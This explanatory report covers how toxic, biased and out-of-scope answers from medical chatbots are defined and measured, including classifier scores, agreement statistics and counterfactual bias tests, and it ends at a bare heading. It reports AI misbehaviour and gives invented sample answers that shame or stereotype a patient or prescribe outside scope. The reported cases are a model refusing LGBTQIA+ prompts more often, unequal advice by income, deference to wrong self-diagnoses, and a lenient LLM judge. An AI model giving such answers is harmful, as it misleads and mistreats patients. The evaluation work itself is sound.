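# Toxic, biased and out-of-scope answers in medical question-answering systems: how they are measured and filtered

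## What counts as a toxic, biased or out-of-scope medical answer

A medical question-answering system is software that answers health questions in free text. Nearly all recent ones run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent prose on almost any subject. Some are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people also use for health questions. Others are narrower services that a hospital, charity or company sets up for one purpose. Either kind can give medically correct answers and still fail the person asking. A toxic answer is insulting or shaming. A biased answer is worse, or different for no good reason, because of who the patient is. An out-of-scope answer does something the operator never meant the system to do, such as prescribing a drug.

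OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that a quarter of adults use chatbots to find out what is causing their symptoms, which is a request for a diagnosis even if the operator didn't intend the system to give one. It also found that 18% use them for health matters they are uncomfortable talking about, and these users probably have the most to lose from a sneering reply.

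### The path of a question through the system

Suppose a charity runs a maternal-health information service. The service may explain how a pregnancy test works or what a scan is for, and it may refer users to a clinic, a helpline or an emergency department. It may not diagnose or prescribe. A user types, "I'm 17, from a Nigerian family, and my period is nine days late. We didn't use anything last month. Am I pregnant? What should I do?"

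Her message first passes through an input filter. A filter is any step outside the main model that blocks, reroutes, edits or replaces a question or an answer. An input filter might send a message about heavy bleeding to the emergency number, or turn away a request for help with a tax return. Many filters are guard models, which are separate models that label a text safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known one, Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts questions and answers into categories that the operator can define.

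Her question passes, and the software places it after the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) prints the very short instructions used in its experiments. For ordinary consumer searches, they cast the model as "a helpful medical knowledge assistant" and ask for useful, complete and scientifically grounded answers. For adversarial questions, which testers write to provoke bad answers, one more sentence warns against bias towards race, gender and geographical location. None of the versions limits diagnosing or prescribing, or tells the model where to refer patients. The charity would need a scoped prompt, which states what the system may and may not do and how to redirect everything else.

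The language model then writes its answer. In some systems, a search step first retrieves passages from a trusted library, such as national guidance on pregnancy testing, and adds them to the model's input. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) evaluates a public-health system of this kind. Retrieval helps mainly with facts, and a model can still phrase accurate guidance cruelly.

The output filter comes last and checks the finished answer before the user sees it. It may block the answer or replace it with a preset warning, and some tools send the answer back to the model for correction. Dong and colleagues use the word "guardrail" for filters on both the model's input and its output. They say accuracy should be handled in the model itself rather than by a guardrail, but they allow guardrails to check for hallucination (content the model has made up), so the division is not entirely clear.

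A filter's position in the system limits what it can catch. An input filter runs before the system generates an answer, so it cannot catch an insult in that answer. An output filter normally checks one answer at a time, so it cannot detect that a different patient with the same question would have received a better one.

### Toxicity

Toxicity is rude, demeaning, shaming or hateful language in an answer, whether or not its medical content is right. The charity's service might reply:

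> Most home tests work from the first day of a missed period, and any pharmacy sells them. You were careless, and now you have to live with it.

A doctor would find no medical errors in this answer. The fault is entirely in the second sentence, which contains no swear words, slurs or threats.

Researchers do not agree on what toxic speech is. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, a 2024 study of online conversation, collects several definitions. Some stress obscene or derogatory language, others personal attacks, and others extremism or harassment. The study also separates toxic speech from hate speech, which attacks a person or group over attributes such as race or religion, though it notes that some writers use "toxic speech" as an umbrella term.

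Other definitions of toxicity include bias. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) includes a prompt for an LLM judge, a language model told to grade another model's answers. The judge scores toxicity from 1 to 5, and the list of toxic content includes biased statements about protected characteristics. A score of 3 can mean a dismissive tone or a subtle bias. That may be adequate for sorting training data, but an operator who sees a 3 cannot tell whether the service was dismissive to everyone or subtly biased against some people.

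### Bias

Bias is a difference in content, quality or tone tied to a patient's identity or background that no medical reason justifies. An answer is also biased if it repeats a stereotype or a false premise about a group. For example:

> I'm sorry you're worried. A late period has many causes, and a home test is a good first step. In Nigerian families these decisions belong to the parents, so please speak to yours before you contact a clinic.

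The tone is kind and the medical sentence is sound, but the answer assumes something about her family that she never said, and it sends her to her parents before the clinic. Suppose the same service simply gives the clinic's number when her question leaves out the words "from a Nigerian family". Two questions that differ only in one such detail are a counterfactual pair, and this pair would expose a difference in the answers that has no medical reason. Some differences do have one. Sickle-cell disease is common in West Africa, so mentioning sickle-cell screening in pregnancy would be good care for this patient, not bias.

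A refusal can also be a biased answer. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (2025) tested several models on medical prompts and found that one, Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku, refused 3 of the 21 prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of the 17 that did not. Most refusals in the study were civil statements that the model could not give medical advice. The counts are very small, though. If three refusals had fallen at random across those 38 prompts, all three would have landed on the identity prompts about one time in six.

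Early work used a narrower definition. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, asked clinicians whether an answer contained information that was inapplicable or inaccurate for one patient group. That question covers advice that fits only one sex, but probably not the stereotype in the Nigerian-family answer. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, widened the definition to six dimensions. In one of their examples, an answer about cancer deaths in a particular group correctly states that people in the group tend to be diagnosed later, but omits the poorer access to testing that helps cause the delay. A reader could blame the patients for the delay even though every sentence in the answer is true.

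"Bias" has another meaning in this literature. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) studies patients who are convinced of the wrong diagnosis and keep pressing it. With simulated patients of this kind, the diagnostic accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and that of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing among four options. This is a serious weakness, but it concerns a model's deference to the user and need not involve anyone's identity.

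### Scope violation

The scope of a system is the set of topics and tasks that its operator has decided it may handle. A scope violation is an answer that goes outside that set, even if its content is correct:

> Pregnancy is the most likely explanation for what you describe. Start taking 400 micrograms of folic acid a day and carry on until the twelfth week.

Both sentences would pass a medical review, but the first is a diagnosis of her case and the second is advice to her on what to take and how much. The charity has its rule because some women, including those on certain epilepsy medicines, need a far higher dose of folic acid, and the service has not taken her history. Singhal and colleagues say more generally that using a language model to diagnose or treat an illness could do much more harm than using it for information about a disease or a medicine.

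An in-scope answer would have explained that a late period has several possible causes, including pregnancy, that a home test can show whether she is pregnant, and that a named clinic will see her confidentially. "Pregnancy is one possible cause" and "pregnancy is the most likely explanation" differ by only a few words, and reasonable operators could set the limit of scope in different places.

Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether an answer is out of scope, because the system's operator sets the scope. Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundation metrics for evaluating effectiveness of healthcare conversations powered by generative AI* that the standard for a good answer depends on the type of user, the medical domain and the task. A doctor may get drug names and doses, while a patient gets simpler recommendations to limit the risk of harm. The folic-acid reply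 would be within scope in a tool for midwives. Studies also define "scope" differently, by topic, task or professional authority, so their results are not always comparable.

Ordinary users test the limits of a system's scope without meaning to. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) classifies what people ask chatbots about health, and its categories include requests to explain one's own symptoms ("Am I pregnant?"), judge how serious a condition is, and find out about treatment. Ruani's 2025 commentary, *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, contrasts "everything chatbots", which will answer on nearly any topic, with purpose-built systems whose developers can restrict what they do. A general chatbot may have no written medical scope for an answer to violate.

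### Where factual error comes in

Some dangerous answers have none of these faults. Ruani describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for table salt. It recommended sodium bromide, and weeks later he was in hospital with bromide poisoning. In Ruani's account, the problem was the recommendation and the missing warning, and the answer did not insult anyone or refer to any group.

Error and bias overlap when the error is about a group. *Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of childhood obesity, cites earlier work in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences in the body. Such claims are also biased because the patients they misdescribe receive worse care. Correcting the facts fixes both problems, but it wouldn't help with the careless-girl answer, which contains no factual error.

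Measurements also suggest that a model's score on one fault is a poor predictor of its score on another. *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication*, published in 2026, scored answers about cancer for toxicity, gender bias, and how similar they stayed when the prompt changed the patient's race. Google's Gemma had the highest gender-bias score of all the models. It also had the highest toxicity of the general-purpose models, though all the toxicity scores were low and Gemma's was only slightly higher than that of Meta's Llama 3 (0.038 against 0.033). Yet Gemma's answers were among the most consistent across racial identities, so the racial comparison alone would have made it look like one of the better models.

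### HealthSearchQA

Several studies take their questions for these tests from HealthSearchQA, a set of 3,173 English consumer health searches that Singhal and colleagues published. They collected the commonly searched questions that a search engine shows for a list of medical conditions and their symptoms. Typical entries are "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" and "Is blood in phlegm serious?"

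The set contains questions but no reference answers, so a person or another program has to judge every reply. Singhal and colleagues drew 100 of the questions at random for detailed rating by clinicians. Pfohl and colleagues later used 1,061 of them as a non-adversarial set alongside their own adversarial questions. The questions show how a system handles everyday queries, but they rarely include anything about who is asking, so a researcher testing for bias usually has to add the patient's identity. They are more useful for testing scope, since a question such as the one about phlegm asks for a judgement of risk.

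### Recall, false positives, precision and kappa

Whatever the fault, a study of a detector (a classifier, a guard model or an LLM judge) comes down to a comparison between what the detector flagged and what was really faulty, usually according to human raters. Suppose the charity collects 1,000 of its service's answers. Its reviewers find 50 of them toxic, and a detector then goes through the same answers:

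| | Faulty | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Three ratios come out of the table:

- **Recall** = flagged faulty answers / all faulty answers = 40/50 = 80%
- **False positive rate** = flagged acceptable answers / all acceptable answers = 95/950 = 10%
- **Precision** = flagged faulty answers / all flagged answers = 40/135, or about 30%

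So the detector finds four in five toxic answers, but seven in ten of its flags are wrong. If the service blocks every flagged answer, 95 patients lose a good answer. Refusing or rerouting a question that was safe to answer, or cutting its answer short, is called over-blocking.

Precision also depends on how rare the fault is. If only 5 answers in 1,000 are toxic, precision drops to about 4% at the same recall and false positive rate. Testers often fill their test sets with provocative questions, where faults are common, so precision measured on these sets will be higher than on ordinary traffic.

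The remaining measure, Cohen's kappa, describes agreement between two raters, who may be people or programs. Raw agreement misleads when one label dominates. In the table the detector and the reviewers agree on 895 answers of 1,000, or 89.5%, but a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the reviewers on 95%. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

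Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. The detector flags 13.5% of answers and the reviewers flag 5%, so chance agreement is 0.135 × 0.05 + 0.865 × 0.95, or about 0.829. Kappa is then (0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829), or roughly 0.39. Kappa is 0 for the detector that never flags anything.

The same thing happens in published data. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three language models label chatbots' answers to mental-health questions. When labeling whether an answer suggested laboratory tests or a specialist, two of the models agreed on 97.58% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.000, because nearly every label was "no" and they did not agree on the exceptions. A different pair agreed on only 79.00% of answers about whether the chatbot suggested managing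 symptoms at home, yet had a kappa of 0.480. The average kappa across all comparisons was 0.118. Liu and colleagues cite 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement and note that many texts ask for 0.80.

Kappa between human raters gives some idea of how well defined a criterion is. In *Healthier LLMs*, two reviewers who judged whether answers were complete reached a kappa of about 0.76 with each other, and an LLM judge reached 0.57 to 0.59 with them. The reviewers agreed less on factual consistency, and the judge's kappa with them was near zero. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, because two reviewers who both overlook the stereotype in the Nigerian-family answer will still agree about it.

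## Scoring toxicity with automatic classifiers

Reviewers need days to check a thousand answers for insults, so many studies instead use a toxicity classifier, a model that scores a text from 0 to 1. Researchers have mostly used Perspective, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, is a set of models that anyone can download and run.

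### From labelled comments to a score

Both tools learned from online comments. Perspective grew out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, and Detoxify was trained on the comment collections that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. For this kind of training, human raters first mark whether each comment is toxic. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and will probably make others quit the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the raters' instructions were looser and let them label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, or only because it might drive people away.

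In the usual design, the classifier converts a comment into a long list of numbers and combines them into one raw value, z, for each attribute that it scores. A standard formula then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of −3 gives about 0.05 and a z of 2 gives 0.88. During training, software compares each score with the raters' label and adjusts the model slightly to bring the score closer to the label. After many thousands of comments, wordings common in toxic comments raise z, and wordings common in civil ones lower it. Nobody writes rules for individual words, so a harmless word can raise the score if it often appeared in abusive comments.

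Perspective gives separate scores for its main attributes, which are toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Researchers have to choose a threshold to turn a score into a yes-or-no label. Some use 0.5 and others 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that papers often leave out the threshold.

A score of 0.7 can mean a 70% chance that the text is toxic only where half of all text is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection with that proportion. If it does mean that there, then in a service where 1 answer in 100 is toxic, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, from 7:3 to about 0.024:1, and the same score corresponds to a probability of roughly 2%. The score also doesn't measure how severe the toxicity is.

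Perspective also scores a text without its context. "You have to live with it" is cruel to a frightened 17-year-old and unremarkable in an answer about a harmless birthmark, but it gets the same score in both cases. The service scores only the first 501 characters of a text (about 80 words of English), a limit that Jigsaw's published documentation omits. A chatbot's answer to a health question is often several times longer, and a researcher who submits such an answer whole gets a score for only the opening, even if the last paragraph contains an insult.

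### Summarising many answers

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers often sample several answers to each question and look at the worst one. The two usual summary measures come from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them in a toxic way. Take n questions and k sampled answers to each, and let s(i, j) be the score of answer j to question i:

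- **Expected maximum toxicity** = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j), the average over all questions of the highest score among the k answers
- **Toxicity probability** = the share of questions for which maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ 0.5, so that at least one of the k answers passes the threshold

Here are invented scores for three questions to the charity's maternal-health service, with four answers to each:

| Question | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Highest |
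|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late period | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Sore breasts | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Herpes in pregnancy | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The expected maximum is (0.62 + 0.06 + 0.48) / 3, or about 0.39, and the toxicity probability is one in three. The plain average of all twelve scores is only 0.14. The 0.48 does not count toward the toxicity probability, but lowering the threshold to 0.45 would include it and double the probability to two in three.

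Both measures rise with the number of sampled answers, k. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^k, which is about 5% for 5 answers and 22% for 25. Results from studies that sampled different numbers of answers are therefore not directly comparable. The rate per answer matters more to a patient, who usually reads only one. The maximum is more useful to an operator who expects many thousands of patients and wants to know how toxic the worst answers can get.

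### Toxicity scores for medical answers

In *MedPerturbing LLMs*, Asgari, Naziri and Seyyed-Kalantari (2025) applied three established toxicity metrics to the medical answers of five general-purpose models. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so they were small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware and far smaller than the models behind the big consumer chatbots. The questions came from MedPerturb and varied the patient's gender, race and age, although *The MedPerturb Dataset*, by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, lists the varied details as gender, style and viewpoint.

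Asgari and colleagues first put the questions to the models without special instructions, then added guidelines for avoiding toxic answers to the prompt. Carefully written guidelines reduced both toxic output and the differences between demographic groups. Instructions written to provoke harmful content were highly effective against all five models. The result on guidelines is encouraging for operators, because adding a few sentences to the system prompt takes little effort. But the models tested were small, and a larger model that rarely gives toxic answers has less room to improve.

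A classifier trained on comments can distort comparisons of toxicity between demographic groups. Models often repeat the patient's description in the answer. If two answers give identical advice but one begins "As a gay man, you may want to ask about..." and the other begins "As a man, you may want to ask about...", the classifier may score the first one higher. A researcher can check for this by swapping the identity words in a finished answer and scoring it again. Any change in the score then comes from the classifier, since the rest of the answer is the same.

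Saha, Churchill and colleagues (2025) give more detailed figures for cancer questions in *Large Language Models for Cancer Communication*. The paper seems to be an earlier version of the 2026 cancer study from the previous section, and it reports the same toxicity scores for Gemma and Llama 3. They collected 4,643 questions about breast and cervical cancer and scored the answers of eight open models with Perspective. Two health communication specialists also rated 50 answers from each model, without knowing which model had written them. One criterion was whether the answer avoided harmful or dangerous advice, rated from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

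| Model | Mean toxicity | Mean "flirtation" | Avoids harm (experts, 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.019 | 0.350 | 1.62 |
| MedAlpaca (medical) | 0.024 | 0.326 | 1.51 |
| Vicuna | 0.025 | 0.309 | 2.11 |
| BioMistral (medical) | 0.028 | 0.263 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 | 0.033 | 0.291 | 2.96 |
| Mistral | 0.033 | 0.341 | 1.54 |
| Meditron (medical) | 0.037 | 0.347 | 1.42 |
| Gemma | 0.038 | 0.311 | 2.76 |

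All the average toxicity scores are far below any threshold in use, and the gap between Gemma and Llama 3 is so small that one answer in 200 scoring 0.9 would nearly account for it. A model that is always slightly brusque can have the same average as one that is polite 199 times and vicious once. The maximum score or the number of answers above a threshold would have been more informative.

The toxicity scores are also almost no help to an operator in judging which model is safe. The two models that the experts rated best, Llama 3 and Gemma, are in the more toxic half of the table. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between toxicity and the experts' rating is about 0.17, so models with higher toxicity scores were rated very slightly better, though this may be chance. One answer that Saha and colleagues print helps explain why. A relative asked why a woman had died three days after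 her first chemotherapy, and BioMistral carried on in the relative's voice: "Please reply me, the whole family is waiting to hear from you." This reply is useless to a grieving family, but it contains nothing that a toxicity classifier would flag.

Perspective scored these answers about cancer 8 to 18 times higher for flirtation than for toxicity. The two attributes need not share a scale, and a flirtation score of 0.3 may be what neutral prose gets. Still, such a score is hard to take at face value for a text about cervical screening, and Saha and colleagues do not report any human check of it.

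### Where comment-trained classifiers go wrong

The best-documented mistake is scoring harmless sentences as toxic because they name an identity. Jigsaw found this in its own early tests with sentences such as "I am a gay man", probably because people so often use those identity words in abuse. It published the problem and ran a public competition on it. Later studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective still flagged LGBTQIA+ content and African-American English disproportionately. Detoxify's documentation warns of similar bias against vulnerable minorities, and adds that the models score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. If a patient swears about her pain and the system quotes her words in its reply, the profanity could push that reply over the threshold.

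These errors are worse in medicine than in a comment section, because a good answer often has to name the group, as in advice on HIV prevention for gay men. If an operator blocks answers that score above a toxicity threshold, the patients who most need specific advice could lose it.

Some developers have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this removes a disproportionate share of writing by and about the same communities and makes the models worse at understanding them. Testing the models for toxicity with Perspective cannot reveal that loss, because the test makes the same errors as the filter.

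Anatomical and sexual-health words ought to cause false positives too, because in comment threads they mostly appear in insults and sexual remarks. An invented example is "The nurse will check your vagina and anus for warts", which is routine clinical information. The measured evidence is weaker than for identity words, and some of it suggests otherwise. In the study by Saha and colleagues, Perspective's average score for sexually explicit content was between 0.025 and 0.037, although every question was about breast or cervical cancer. Either those words are too clinical to raise the score much, or the average hides a few high scores. The operator of a sexual-health service would have to test the classifier on their own answers.

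Classifiers can also make the opposite error and give a harmful sentence a low score. Another invented answer is "Black patients generally feel less pain, so a mild painkiller is often sufficient." The claim is false and could harm a patient, but it would probably score near zero because its tone is calm and it contains no insult. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, meaning hostility that a reader recognises only with background knowledge. Recognising a medical myth takes even more background knowledge. Missing this sentence isn't really a flaw in a toxicity classifier, since the sentence is biased rather than toxic, but an operator may take the low score as a sign that the answers are fair.

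Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem if the classifier measures the wrong thing. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Political tweets are fairly similar to the comments Perspective was trained on, but medical answers are less so.

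Toxicity scores also vary with the language of the text. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In another test in the review by Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive word in Hindi scored only 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Comparisons between languages, such as the comparison of health answers in 15 languages in *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), therefore depend partly on how well the classifier handles each language.

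### A detector trained on medical text

A classifier trained on medical text can handle some of these cases better. Salavati, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Detection of Inappropriate Language in Medical School Curricula*, worked with about 500 documents from the University of Washington School of Medicine, more than 12,000 pages of slides, syllabi and readings. Trained annotators had marked excerpts that describe people in inappropriate terms, including outdated terms such as "mental retardation" and terms that define people by an illness, such as "diabetics".

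Whether a word is appropriate depends on its context. "Alcoholics" is inappropriate under these rules, but "alcoholic hepatitis" is the name of a disease, and "psychomotor retardation" is a correct clinical term for slowed movement and thought. Salavati and colleagues included excerpts with such acceptable uses in the training data so that the classifier could not succeed by matching words alone. They then added excerpts from the same teaching materials that mention sex, age or illness but that the annotators had not flagged.

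When the only acceptable examples were the annotators' own, DistilBERT, a small language model, reached a precision of 0.473 and a recall of 0.792. Adding the extra excerpts raised these to 0.652 and 0.846. It also raised the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random inappropriate excerpt above a random acceptable one, from 0.870 to 0.943. The AUC rose most, from 0.727 to 0.910, for a separate classifier that detected only language defining people by their illness. In this category, "alcoholic" can be either a label for a person or part of a diagnosis.

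Salavati and colleagues also prompted several general language models to do the same job. Two Llama models flagged every excerpt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.550. A problem with the prompt weakens this comparison. Every example in the example prompt printed in the paper is labeled as inappropriate language, even though the explanations for several of them, including an excerpt on alcoholic hepatitis, call the wording acceptable. A model that followed these examples would flag nearly everything.

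The Llama models flagged every excerpt, so their precision of 0.179 equals the share of inappropriate excerpts in the test. If DistilBERT faced the same mix, its precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 10%. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 8% in a collection where only 1 excerpt in 100 is inappropriate. The detector would therefore work poorly as an automatic block, but Salavati and colleagues intend it as a first pass for human reviewers, who can discard the false alarms.

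The detector also measures something narrower than toxicity. The annotators objected to "78y/o female", because they wanted "woman" for an individual patient, and to "older adults" without an age range. Many kind and accurate answers contain such phrases. But a shaming answer such as "You were careless, and now you have to live with it" falls outside the detector's definition because it doesn't describe anyone's social identity. An operator who wants to catch shaming answers would need to collect and label examples of them, ideally together with blunt but acceptable answers such as "Smoking caused this damage, and stopping now will slow it."

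Testers of newer models have moved away from word-based scores. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) ran 690 clinical scenarios, written to provoke failures, on eleven models. Toxicity was one of nine categories. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, graded each answer on a rubric with seven dimensions, and people checked about 10% of the answers, including all the high-risk ones. The models' average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984 out of 1. These averages combine all the categories, so a high average doesn't specifically show that a model's tone is respectful. It can also hide a total failure on a single scenario. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one.

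A rubric can cover things that a toxicity score can't, such as whether an answer sends a patient with chest pain to hospital. But the human reviewers found that the judge tended to score unsafe answers with empathetic phrasing too highly, for instance in cases of suicidal thoughts or chest pain. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI, so the ranking of models should be treated with some caution. The finding about the judge is less of a concern because it counts against their own method.

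### The closure of Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new model's answers or to check an old study that used it by rerunning the scoring.

Comparisons over time were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 of its sentence openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely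 used benchmark. A developer who scored a new model in 2023 and compared it with figures published in 2020 could have reported an improvement that came entirely from changes to the classifier.

Work from before 2025 on "detoxifying" language models is now mostly of historical interest. Several of those methods learned from Perspective's labels, and their developers then used Perspective to measure the results. A model could therefore do well by avoiding anything Perspective rated as toxic, including harmless mentions of gay patients. The reported reductions in toxicity may well be real, but nobody can work out how much of each reflects less toxic text and how much reflects fewer words that raise Perspective's score.

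Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets. Researchers can score the same snippets with a replacement classifier and compare the results. However, the archive can't supply scores for new medical answers, and a conversion between old and new scores that works for online comments may not work for advice about contraception. A team that wants to continue its own series of measurements has to save its answers and their Perspective scores before the service closes, then score the same answers with the new tool.

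None of the obvious replacements for Perspective is fully equivalent to it. Anyone can keep a fixed copy of Detoxify, which avoids silent retraining, but it covers 7 languages to Perspective's 18 and also derives from Jigsaw's comment data. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI may change the underlying model without changing its name. Guard models let the operator define toxicity, so a medical service could include shaming, but scores based on different definitions aren't comparable. Hartmann and colleagues did not test these tools against each other. They recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers alongside them, and disclose the settings and prompt of any LLM judge.

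## Testing for bias by changing who the patient is

A toxicity score describes a single answer, so it cannot show whether the system would have advised another patient differently. In a counterfactual test, researchers ask the system two questions that differ only in who the patient is (a counterfactual pair) and compare the advice.

### The steps of the test

The charity that runs the maternal-health service could proceed like this:

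1. It collects real questions and sets aside those in which the detail it plans to change ought to affect the answer.
2. It writes a second version of each question that differs in one detail. This can be an identity detail, such as "from a Nigerian family", or a detail of style, such as hesitant wording.
3. It puts both versions to the service in separate conversations, with the same settings.
4. It reduces each answer to something countable, such as whether it tells the patient to see a clinician that day.
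5. It asks the original version again, unchanged, to learn how often the advice changes for no reason.

A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. At a temperature of zero, the model picks the most likely word each time, though answers from commercial services can still vary a little.

### Flip rate, net shift and the noise floor

Suppose the charity tests 500 pairs. The original questions don't mention the patient's background, and the changed versions add "from a Nigerian family". The charity counts how often the service tells her to see a clinician that day:

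| | Changed version: yes | Changed version: no |
|---|---|---|
| Original: yes | 180 | 12 |
| Original: no | 30 | 278 |

In 30 pairs the added words moved the answer towards more care, and in 12 pairs towards less. Three figures summarise this:

- **Flip rate** = (30 + 12) / 500 = 8.4%, the share of pairs in which the advice changed
- **Net shift** = (30 − 12) / 500 = 3.6 percentage points, the difference between the two groups in how often they get the advice
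- **McNemar's statistic** = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 324 / 42, or about 7.7

McNemar's test checks whether the flips go in one direction more often than chance would explain. If there were no real difference, the test would give a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 7.7 or more about 0.55% of the time. A value of 7.7 is therefore good evidence of a difference if the charity tested only one background. If it tested ten, a common correction would lower the 5% limit to 0.5%, and this result would narrowly miss it.

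Now suppose that the advice changes in 6% of cases when the charity asks the same question twice. With this noise floor, about 30 of the 500 pairs would have changed anyway, so it would be wrong to report that 8.4% of patients get different advice because of their background. The excess is 2.4 percentage points, or 12 pairs, and even this could be chance, because two samples of 500 with the same true rate would differ by at least that much roughly one time in seven.

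Noise distorts the net shift less, because random flips go in both directions about equally often and tend to cancel out. McNemar's test already allows for them. The evidence of bias in this example is therefore the split of 30 flips against 12, and the flip rate adds little. In other cases, the flip rate is the better evidence. With 21 flips each way, the net shift and McNemar's statistic would both be zero. But if the noise floor were only 1%, a flip rate of 8.4% would still show that the patient's background affected the advice, with some patients getting more care because of it and others less.

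Testers can reduce random differences between answers by asking each version several times and taking the majority answer. If a service recommends a clinic visit 80% of the time, two single answers differ in 32% of cases, but two majority answers, each based on five tries, differ in only 11%. Reducing this noise also reduces the number of question pairs needed. When 8% of pairs flip, the charity needs about 1,570 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true net shift of 2 percentage points. If repeats cut the flips to 4% without changing the shift, half as many pairs are enough.

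### Which patients get more care

Omar and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. For the same clinical details, the models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often when the patient was described as high-income, and advised no further testing more often when the patient was described as low-income.

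More care isn't always better for the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the same study, reports that the models more often sent patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. An unnecessary invasive procedure doesn't benefit a patient, so a tester has to decide which direction is harmful for each outcome before interpreting a net shift.

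In a study this large, even a small effect can be statistically significant. With 50,000 pairs and the flip rate from the charity's example, a net shift of only 0.3 percentage points would give a McNemar's statistic of 5.4, which is significant at the 5% level. Mount Sinai describes the changes as occasional. The direction of the income result is more worrying than its significance, because it matches a familiar inequality in real care.

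*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance status, but fewer by education. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often than insured ones and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's. Researchers can't easily combine such findings into one estimate because studies measure bias differently. A 2025 systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that studies used accuracy scores, probability indices and the percentage of cases that depict each group, among other measures.

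### Models compared with medical students

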